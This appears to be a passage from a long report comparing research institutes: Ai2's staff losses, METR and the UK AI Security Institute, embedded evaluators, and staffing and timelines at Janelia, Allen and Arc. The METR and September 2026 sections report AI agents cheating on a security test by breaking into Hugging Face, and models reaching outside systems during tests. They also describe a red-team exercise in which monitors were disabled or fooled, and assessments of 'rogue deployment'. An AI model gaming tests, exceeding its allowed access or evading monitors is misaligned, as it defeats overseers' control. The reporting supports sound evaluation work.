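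Ordinary competition for staff explains that better. Suleyman's team, formed in November 2025, was trying to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI and needed people who could train good models efficiently. It also hired from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't short of computing power, so a shortage can't be the only reason people leave for Microsoft. Researchers also tend to move in groups. Lebrecht had already worked with Farhadi at Xnor.ai and Apple, and once a chief executive and a project's co-leader have gone, the rest of the team has less reason to stay.

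Ai2 had already raised pay to keep its staff. Aniruddha Kembhavi, who led its computer vision research, earned $533,000 in 2022 and $747,000 in 2024, and Farhadi earned $2.1 million in 2024. These salaries are very high for a nonprofit, but they were not enough to keep the Olmo team together. Nobody has published what Microsoft offered.

The dates suggest that competition alone doesn't explain Farhadi's departure. Six months before March 2026 is September 2025, one month after the fund's public launch and two months before Microsoft formed the team he joined. He was probably thinking about leaving before that job existed, though Microsoft may have been talking to people before it announced anything.

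Most likely, Farhadi left because Ai2 could not support his ambitions, and Microsoft then found it easy to recruit a team whose leader had gone and whose future funding looked uncertain. If so, the main lesson is that the fund could have reduced the risk of losing the Olmo team fairly cheaply by promising it several years of support. That would have helped even though philanthropy cannot pay for frontier AI and the fund could not have matched Microsoft's computers. The Allen Institute did not face this risk with its atlas makers, because no company was trying to hire all of them at once.

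University posts also made leaving easier. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna were professors while they worked at Ai2, and they kept those posts when they went to Microsoft.

### Since the departures

Ai2 has kept going. On May 7, 2026, it announced that the first OMAI computing cluster was running. GeekWire reported that the machines are outside Austin, Texas, where Cirrascale manages them. Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, had stayed, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team who had left, returned as its research lead. His return doesn't make up for the loss of at least six researchers, but he came back under the same limits on money and computing that supposedly drove the others out.

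Clark's stated priorities include the science of how models behave, AI for scientific research, robotics and the environment. Ai2's news from August to November 2026 fits this broader program. Six of the nine items were about robots, climate, satellite images, or AI for science and medicine, and the other three were about language models, including new software for training larger ones. News items don't show how Ai2 spends its money, but these suggest that its applied work has grown without replacing its work on language models.

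Outside money increasingly pays for the applied side. In 2025, Ai2 and Google Cloud each put $10 million into an alliance that uses AI to study cancer (Ai2, 2025). According to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026), Google gave about $5 million more, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead. Sponsors like these choose the project, so their gifts are much less flexible than the general support Ai2 used to get from Allen's estate.

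Ai2 still had no permanent chief executive in late 2026. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, which cites figures from August, calls Clark the interim chief. None of Ai2's announcements through November named a successor. The previous search took ten months. Hilf has said the board wants a scientist with experience running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and admits that this combination is rare.

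The institute released its newest open model on December 1, 2026, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. The model has 4 billion weights and does online research by searching and reading sources. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments. The first major OMAI model will be a harder test of the remaining team. Ai2 expected to release it about 18 months into the project, or around February 2027.

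## Evaluation and interpretability organizations that exist today

Ai2's researchers can inspect every part of the models they build, but organizations that test AI for dangerous abilities usually need a company's permission to see anything the public can't. The two most relevant to a larger institute are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Both took shape in 2023, so their records are much shorter than Janelia's.

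### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. It began as the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4 before its release. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the center and took its present name that December.

METR is still small. In November 2026 its website listed at least 27 researchers and engineers, all with the title "Technical Staff", and six people in operations, as well as its leaders and policy staff.

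METR's income has grown quickly. According to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR got about $17 million through the TED program that later funded Arc's virtual cell, as its share of $38 million for a joint project with the think tank RAND. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about half of what Ai2 spent in 2024 alone, and donors may take years to pay it. The donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office.

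METR takes no money from AI companies, and *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept free use of the companies' models, in amounts it describes as significant. If a company withdrew this access, METR's donors could probably pay for the use of public models, but they could not buy access to unreleased ones.

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from individuals. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from AI company employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. This keeps its income from depending on people who own the companies' shares, but it also excludes some of the people most likely to give. Barnes wrote in the same post that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies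 meant fundraising limited whom METR could hire. Ai2 had the same trouble with salaries, though it did not have to turn donors away.

### How METR gets access

At first METR had no formal right to see any model before its release. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". The companies gave it some access to unreleased models and some free computing resources, but made no lasting commitment.

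Many outside evaluators still work on roughly those terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the word.

METR had much better access than this in the spring of 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies told it how they used those models themselves. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents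 could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents. Nobody could have run this experiment from outside the company. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have raised an alert almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat because they do their hard thinking in readable text.

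Companies will share such things only with people who can keep them secret. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. Still, an evaluator that holds four rival companies' secrets has to spend money on security that Janelia's fly labs never needed.

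### The time horizon and its upper limit

METR's best-known work doesn't require confidential information, because it mostly concerns models that anyone can use. In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and gives the length of task that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and computer security, and a program can mark the answers. For most of them, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to finish as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR's staff check for runs in which the model cheated, and they fit a curve to the results. The curve has the form

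p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A model with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do, so it does not work alone for two hours. Its odds of success also vary from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

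METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. *Why donate?* puts this first in a short list of METR's achievements, which is reasonable because forecasters needed a single number they could follow from one model to the next.

The task set soon became too limited to measure long time horizons reliably. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it grew in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31. On May 8, when the original measure was 14 months old, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

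The reason is partly statistical. To locate h, METR needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it passes. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on the few it still fails and on how accurately METR knows the time people need for them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that errors in the human times alone could have inflated the best models' horizons, and that correcting for them might lower the figures by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. METR (2026) had already warned against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

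Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR would have to pay for 300 hours of skilled work to time three experts on a 100-hour task, and some of the experts might fail. METR also has to keep most of its tasks private, or developers could train models on them.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's extended measurements, which include much longer tasks. They concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach the limit of a task set with room for horizons four times as long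 as today's in about seven months. METR therefore has to keep building new task sets, whereas the Allen Institute could build its mouse atlas once and then maintain it.

It also added tasks with no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are closer to real research, but people have to grade them, and in the first case METR's researchers were grading attempts at their own job.

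Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizon has always been misleading, because tasks that a program can mark are tidier than real work. He says internal OpenAI figures show that the length of real tasks AI can handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than real work. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with no knowledge of the project could do in two hours, and it has found that models do worse on messier work.

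The dispute is therefore about whether the gap between tidy and messy work stays the same size. If it does, METR's trend still shows how fast AI is improving, even though the absolute numbers are too high. Naam thinks the gap is widening, but a few months of data, mostly from one company, are not enough to show whether he is right.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute the job of studying the most advanced AI so that the country would not be "caught off guard". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would work more closely with the national security agencies and have a new team for criminal misuse.

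UK AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in an older description on its website. It also reports funding of £66 million a year (close to $90 million), about two-thirds of Janelia's operating budget. It has teams for policy, operations and strategy, and priority access to government computing worth more than £1 billion. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and is now also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

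Taxpayers fund the institute, as they did Perutz's laboratory in Cambridge, and the institute says the government has made long-term commitments. This funding is more predictable than METR's donations, but it comes with civil service rules. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. Slow security clearance can also prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified meetings. Many leading AI experts are foreigners, so the residence rule probably hurts the institute more than it would an ordinary department.

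British law doesn't require companies to submit models, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements, as METR does. It has one advantage over METR, which is that it can draw on the government's own knowledge of weapons and hacking. Companies can't get that from a nonprofit.

The institute is independent of the companies in a different way from METR. The government funds it, but also wants to use the companies' products. The government's press release announcing the institute's new name quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who looked forward to "exploring how Anthropic's AI assistant Claude could help UK government agencies". The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers working on making AI do what people intend. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and had funded 60 projects, and its partners include Anthropic and OpenAI.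 METR would not accept the companies' money under such an arrangement.

The institute's most widely shared product is probably Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. METR moved its time-horizon measurements to Inspect in January 2026 and has since released Hawk, its own free software for running evaluations at large scale. At least one government unit uses it. Rubin thought universities neglected tools like these, and both came from organizations that employ engineers to build them.

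### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers need more access to a model than testers do. A tester can learn a lot by sending a model text and reading its replies. To find out why the model gave a reply, a researcher has to read the numbers it computed along the way, and usually has to change some of them to see what happens. Companies that keep their weights secret do not sell that access, so their own employees are best placed to study the inside of the most capable models.

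Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all had interpretability teams. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers showed how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, finished a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The pattern for "rabbit" was already active inside the model before it started the second line, so it had chosen the rhyme in advance. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Outsiders could read the paper but could not repeat the experiment on the same model.

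Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched the nonprofit Transluce in 2024. It builds tools that explain AI systems. Its researchers tried an early one on an open model that answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The tool showed activity in neurons associated with Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:8. When the researchers turned those neurons off, the model answered correctly more often.

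Goodfire, which helped Arc interpret its DNA model, is a company whose investors have included Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. That price, if accurate, is well above the entire $3.1 billion fund that supports Ai2. A charity hiring interpretability researchers would be competing with offers of that size.

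Outsiders can study open models without a company's permission if they have enough chips. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 series has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes in a standard format. Holding them takes more than ten of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and few university labs have that many to spare.

The National Deep Inference Fabric loads large open models onto shared computers. Northeastern University in Boston runs it, and the National Science Foundation funded it with $9 million. A researcher uses a free tool called NNsight to write a short program that specifies which of the model's internal numbers to read or change. The server runs the program along with the model and sends back the results. Many people can use the same loaded copy, so researchers don't need their own chips.

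This is a shared facility like Janelia's, but its users work at many institutions. It got less than an eighth of what the same agency pledged to Ai2's open models. It can host only models whose weights are available, so researchers can't use it to study Claude.

### The promises of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Claude models also got into outside organizations' real systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. On September 12, Amodei called for slower development of advanced AI and promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On September 29, the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House,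 agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these steps are voluntary.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies could address a weakness of ordinary evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know how well a test result predicts a model's behavior outside the test. Someone inside the company can see how the model was trained and what it does in daily use.

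Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

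METR's arrangement is closer to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR keeps the six apart from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

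Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR published a large study of Anthropic on November 5. It had started on August 12, a month before Amodei's promise, so the promise can't be the only reason for the study. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of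 the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since METR also worries about a faster race. But METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. The blogger thezvi regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR had said it saw no major bottlenecks in the next 12 months but was not confident of this. Readers therefore cannot check the part of the argument that matters most for whether the speed-up will continue. The right to publish without a veto is worth having, but it does less to ensure that the evidence is published along with the conclusion.

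OpenAI has moved more slowly. In early October it fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Later that month METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

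On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and a longer follow-up is planned for early 2027.
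- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor training and fix faults, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors get access to material that outsiders rarely see, such as training data, source code and checkpoints. Thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, welcomed this access but did not think it met Altman's promise. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The METR project is also narrower than METR had proposed. The three dismissed researchers agreed that OpenAI had retreated from its commitment.

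Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI has considerable control over what Apollo publishes, though not a veto. OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

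## Staff scientists and engineers compared with investigator-led labs

METR gives all its researchers and engineers the title Technical Staff and has no lab heads. A much larger institute has to decide how many people will lead labs and choose their own questions, and how many will be staff scientists who often work on questions someone else chose.

The biology campuses made different choices, but only Janelia has released enough numbers to estimate its mix of scientists. Rubin and O'Shea's 2019 figures imply that staff scientists made up roughly 55% of the scientists at Janelia, which is best known for its small independent labs. That share includes staff scientists inside the labs as well as those in project teams and shared facilities.

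| Institute | Size of lab or team | Share of staff scientists | Length of appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia (2019) | Labs: under 5, plus the leader. Project teams: about 12 | About 55% (estimate) | New leaders: 5 years, renewable once. Senior leaders: 7 years, renewable once. Staff: long-term, not permanent |
| Allen Institute, brain science (2016) | 310 staff on a "handful" of projects | No figure | No figure |
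| Arc Institute | Core Investigators: up to 18. Science Fellows: 2 to 4. Technology Centers: 10 to 20 planned | No figure | Core Investigators: 8 years, renewable. Fellows: 5 years. Center staff: permanent |
| HHMI investigators at universities (1990s) | 10 to 25 | No figure | Usually 5 years, renewable |

The Allen Institute probably has the highest share of staff scientists of the three, since it has few independent labs. Arc's "permanent" posts are only a few years old, so nobody knows how it would treat the people in them if a donor withdrew.

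### Starting and stopping

Arc argues that guaranteed budgets let an investigator drop a failing project at once. A member of a managed team who thinks the project is a mistake has to persuade the managers, who may have bought machines and hired dozens of people for it.

But the team's members lose less when a project stops. An investigator who abandons five years of work has little to show the next employer and so has a strong reason to carry on, whereas a staff engineer can move to another project on the same salary. The investigator's advantage is therefore probably greatest in the first year or two. After that, somebody else may have to end the work, as Janelia's managers did in 2026.

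Managed teams also cope better when a leader leaves. A university lab usually breaks up when its professor goes, but the Allen Institute's atlas project lost its founding director within a year and still met its deadline. When Arc advertised for a director of its cellular models center, the planned staff of about 15 already included a stem cell group, with a leader and four members, that had been working without a director, according to Arc Institute's *Senior Director, Cellular Models Technology Center*. At Ai2, however, much of the Olmo team followed its leaders to Microsoft. A team can outlast its leader only if most of its members stay, and a competitor may find it easier to hire a whole team than to recruit the same people from ten universities.

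### Credit and the next job

In the life sciences, credit for a paper depends mostly on the order of names. The junior scientist who did the work comes first, the head of the lab comes last, and everyone else gets less credit the further they are from either end.

Suppose a postdoc has three years before she needs a job. She can work on her own question and be first author, or she can help build a dataset that will take five years and be the fourteenth author on its paper. The dataset may be worth far more to biology but do very little for her career. Even if she cares a great deal about it, she may be right to avoid it, because she will be applying for jobs before the paper appears, and a hiring committee can't tell what the fourteenth author did. If she spends a year writing instructions and fixing other people's software, she may have no paper at all.

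A scientist or engineer in a long-term staff post has a manager who has seen her work and can wait until a tool is finished before judging it. She also has less need to keep her methods to herself, because colleagues who use them are not competing with her for her next job.

*The Arc Model* also promises to free Arc's investigators from this pressure by separating career survival from "rapid publications, single-author credit, and project-based timelines". That promise covers the heads of labs, but their students and postdocs will still look for jobs elsewhere.

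Secure posts solve only part of the problem, because credit that only one employer can see is of little use elsewhere. *From Recruitment to Retirement* describes a 2024 survey and workshop for staff at Swedish research facilities. Workshop participants found Sweden a stable and attractive place to work and said they kept developing their skills, but they saw the lack of recognition for their expertise as a barrier to a lasting career.

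### The Howard Hughes study

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, although he said his NIH funding would have ended if it had failed. The method worked within four years, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

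*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) examines whether scientists take more of these risks when failure harms them less. It compares HHMI investigators with similar scientists who depended on NIH grants, and it has the best causal evidence on long, flexible funding.

NIH funded specified projects, and renewal depended heavily on results. HHMI appointed people, usually for five years, and at renewal asked for only their five most notable papers. If it ended an appointment, it kept funding the scientist for two more years. It was also more lenient at the first review, when it ended 15.5% of appointments, than at the second, when it ended 28% of the remainder. A scientist's recent record predicted the outcome of the second review but not the first.

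These terms matched Manso's theory that an employer who wants people to explore should tolerate early failure and reward later success. The employer should also commit in advance not to dismiss people for poor early results, even if dismissal later looks sensible. By that reasoning, Janelia's decision to close two research areas early could make its future group leaders more cautious, however good its reasons.

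HHMI does not pick its investigators at random, so the economists compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes from five other charities. The prizes were too small to run a lab on, so the winners still needed grants. The economists estimated how likely HHMI would have been to choose each scientist, using factors such as career age, type of lab, previous funding and important papers, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled its investigators. They dropped anyone without a reasonable counterpart, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

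HHMI appointment raised investigators' number of papers by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% of papers from the same year by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful paper from before the appointment. The subjects of their papers, as measured by standard keywords, overlapped about 10% less with their earlier work.

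The two groups' output was about the same for three years and diverged only after four or five. Janelia reviews new group leaders after five years, so reviewers who looked only at highly cited papers would judge them just as the benefit was starting to show.

The main weakness of this evidence is that HHMI's judges might be good at spotting people who are about to do something new, which Azoulay and colleagues admit they can't rule out. The extra flops are evidence against the simplest version of this objection, because picking future stars would not be expected to increase failures. Another weakness is that HHMI investigators had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that HHMI funds only exceptionally promising scientists, so nobody knows how well the program would work on a larger scale.

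The study also provides no direct evidence about Janelia, which opened in the last year the data cover. The investigators ran labs of 10 to 25 students, postdocs and technicians at universities and other research institutions, where they already had jobs. If HHMI dropped them, they had to go back to writing grant applications, whereas a Janelia group leader who fails a review has to find a new job. Arc's investigators are in a position more like that of the HHMI investigators, since many can keep a university post. The results are good evidence for patient internal funding, but they can't show whether tiny labs, posts without tenure or large numbers of staff scientists help.

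### Later evidence on funding

According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Veugelers and colleagues found in 2022 that early-career scientists who won grants from the European Research Council were more likely to do risky work than applicants who had been turned down, but senior winners were not.

The same article describes a comparison of Japanese projects. Those with competitive grants were on average more novel than those paid for from their institution's own block funding, which is more like a campus's internal funding. But this held only for high-status scientists, and among low-status scientists the projects with competitive grants were less novel. A campus that hires young leaders might therefore gain more from internal funding than one that hires famous ones.

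Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed American professors and found that longer grants would increase risk-taking only among those with tenure. A professor who faces a tenure decision in three years still faces it if the grant lasts seven. The European result, which seems to contradict this finding, compared having a grant with not having one, while the survey varied a grant's length. The professors were responding to hypothetical grants (Nature, 2024), so their answers may not match what they would do with real money. HHMI had already lengthened its grants from five years to seven in 2017.

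One part of NIH has tried terms closer to HHMI's, giving five-year grants that support a scientist's whole program. The Good Science Project reports that in 2022 the director of that part of NIH presented unpublished data showing that recipients had "slightly higher productivity and citations" than comparable scientists on standard grants. The result is more impressive because the recipients had accepted the prospect of 12% less money in return for fewer applications and a longer term. However, paper counts over a few years are a poor test of whether flexible money leads to unusual discoveries.

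### How long skills stay

The best evidence on staff careers concerns gaps in funding. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow people in labs that relied on a single standard NIH grant. If the funding lapsed for more than 30 days, their chance of not working in the United States rose by three percentage points, or 40%. Most people stayed, but about half of those pushed out seem to have left the country for good, and they were 90% less likely to publish.

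Much longer interruptions followed in 2025. In April the government froze the grant of Joan Brugge, who studies breast cancer at Harvard, and did not restore it until September. By then she had lost seven of her 18 staff, according to WUSF's *After NIH grant cuts, breast cancer research at Harvard slowed* (2026). She found private money for two of the posts, but applicants were wary.

Sean Eddy, also at Harvard, builds software that scientists around the world use to compare DNA and protein sequences. Texas Public Radio's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reported that he had let go almost all of his dozen or more staff after NIH ended his funding. He estimates that the loss set his lab back ten years. Thousands of labs may depend on a tool like his, but the people who understand it best can lose their jobs when a single grant ends.

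Universities do have staff scientists, often by accident. *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, a case study of one British university, describes eleven career researchers, eight of whom had drifted into the role. Some knew one instrument or model so well that nobody could estimate the cost of replacing them. Yet the researchers usually could not lead a grant application, because many funders required the leader to have a permanent post.

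An endowed campus can avoid most of these interruptions, but its managers can still end the work. Janelia gave its rodent labs about three years' notice, which is far better than a termination letter but still breaks up a group.

None of this shows that a lab with more staff scientists discovers more. The Institute for Progress's *Expanding Pathways for Career Research Scientists in Academia* argues that experienced staff make teams more productive, particularly in fields that rely on software, and keep knowledge in the lab as students come and go. That is plausible, but the document is a proposal to create more such posts. In 2016, *Staff scientists in the workforce*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, listed the relative productivity of different staffing models as a question that still needed study. There has been no equivalent of the HHMI study for staff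 scientists.

### Whether staff-heavy institutes have ideas

Critics say staff-heavy institutes carry out other people's ideas well but have few of their own. The record partly supports this. The Allen Institute adopted its staining method from Gregor Eichele, and Janelia's GCaMP team improved a sensor that researchers in Japan had invented. Age may make the problem worse, because engineers who never leave an institute grow older while a lab keeps replacing its postdocs. Gaulin's *How Researcher Productivity Shifts and What It Means for Lab Operations* describes a study in *Science* which found that researchers produce novel work throughout their careers but are more likely to overturn established ideas when they are young.

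Staff at the Allen Institute and on the GCaMP team were doing what their managers had hired them to do, but staff with more freedom have had important ideas. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, who found the effect behind the transistor, were salaried employees of Bell Labs. At Arc, the staff scientist Matthew Durrant helped lead both the bridge RNA work and the Evo models. METR developed its time horizon measure without any lab heads.

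The objection is therefore stronger against fixed projects than against staff posts. Durrant was an employee, like the technicians on the Allen Institute's surveys, but he could change what he worked on.

### Matching the arrangement to the problem

Investigator-led labs suit problems that nobody yet has a method for solving, when a few people can try an idea with few resources and most ideas will fail. Managed teams suit work that has already succeeded on a small scale and now needs to be done thousands of times to the same standard, then maintained for years. Dividing the mouse brain atlas among 20 independent labs would have been wasteful, because each would have had its own way of cutting brains.

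Large subjects often contain both kinds of problem. Janelia plans to map every connection in the brain of the transparent fish *Danionella*, as it did for the fruit fly, according to Michigan Public (2026). The fish has about three times as many neurons as the fly, but Janelia's staff know how to make such a map. Nobody has an established method for working out how those neurons together produce the fish's social behavior. That work needs lab heads willing to risk several years of their careers, and Janelia is looking for them just after telling six to eight others to close their labs.

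## How long each institute took to produce landmark results

HHMI decided to build Janelia in 2001, began construction in 2003 and opened the campus in October 2006. In July 2013 Janelia scientists published GCaMP6, a calcium sensor far more sensitive than earlier versions. GCaMP6, one of Janelia's most widely used tools, came twelve years after the decision to build, ten years after construction began and a little under seven years after the campus opened.

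A landmark result is a finding, tool or dataset that many groups outside the institute came to rely on. The table gives the time to publication or, for datasets, to release.

| Result | Date | Years since the decision or first planning | Years since opening or launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia: GCaMP6 | July 2013 | 12 | 7 |
| Janelia: lattice light-sheet microscope | October 2014 | 13 | 8 |
| Janelia: partial fly brain map | January 2020 | 19 | 13 |
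| Janelia: male fly nervous system | October 2025 | 24 | 19 |
| Allen Institute: mouse brain atlas | September 2006 | 4 to 5 | 3 |
| Allen Institute: first human brain maps | May 2010 | 8 to 9 | 7 |
| Allen Institute: cell types of the whole mouse brain | December 2023 | 21 to 22 | 20 |
| Arc Institute: bridge RNA | June 2024 | No figure | 2.5 |
| Arc Institute: Evo | November 2024 | No figure | 3 |

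In September 2003 the Allen Institute reported two years of planning, which points to a start in 2001, but when it finished the mouse atlas it traced the idea to a meeting Paul Allen held with leading scientists in 2002. The atlas was quick from either date. On September 26, 2006, three years and ten days after announcing the project, the institute announced that the atlas was complete, and *Nature* published the paper online that December. Early progress was slower, with the first major data release coming on December 13, 2004, more than eight months after the promised date.

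Part of the difference in time between the two institutes comes from how they got their buildings. The Allen Institute rented a laboratory and started work, whereas HHMI spent five years planning, building and hiring before Janelia opened. Counting from Janelia's opening leaves out those years, which a donor choosing between renting and building should include.

Arc looks like the fastest of the three, partly because Hsu already ran a lab at Berkeley when Arc launched in December 2021. Arc is also only about five years old, so any landmark result it has must have come quickly. If it had started a project as slow as Janelia's fly map on its first day, the result would not appear until about 2038.

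### Eric Betzig's two microscopes

Eric Betzig, a physicist at Janelia, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for microscopes that show details smaller than half a wavelength of light, which scientists had long presumed impossible. HHMI dates his method, PALM, to 2006 and describes Betzig and his partner, Harald Hess, as "scientists at Janelia".

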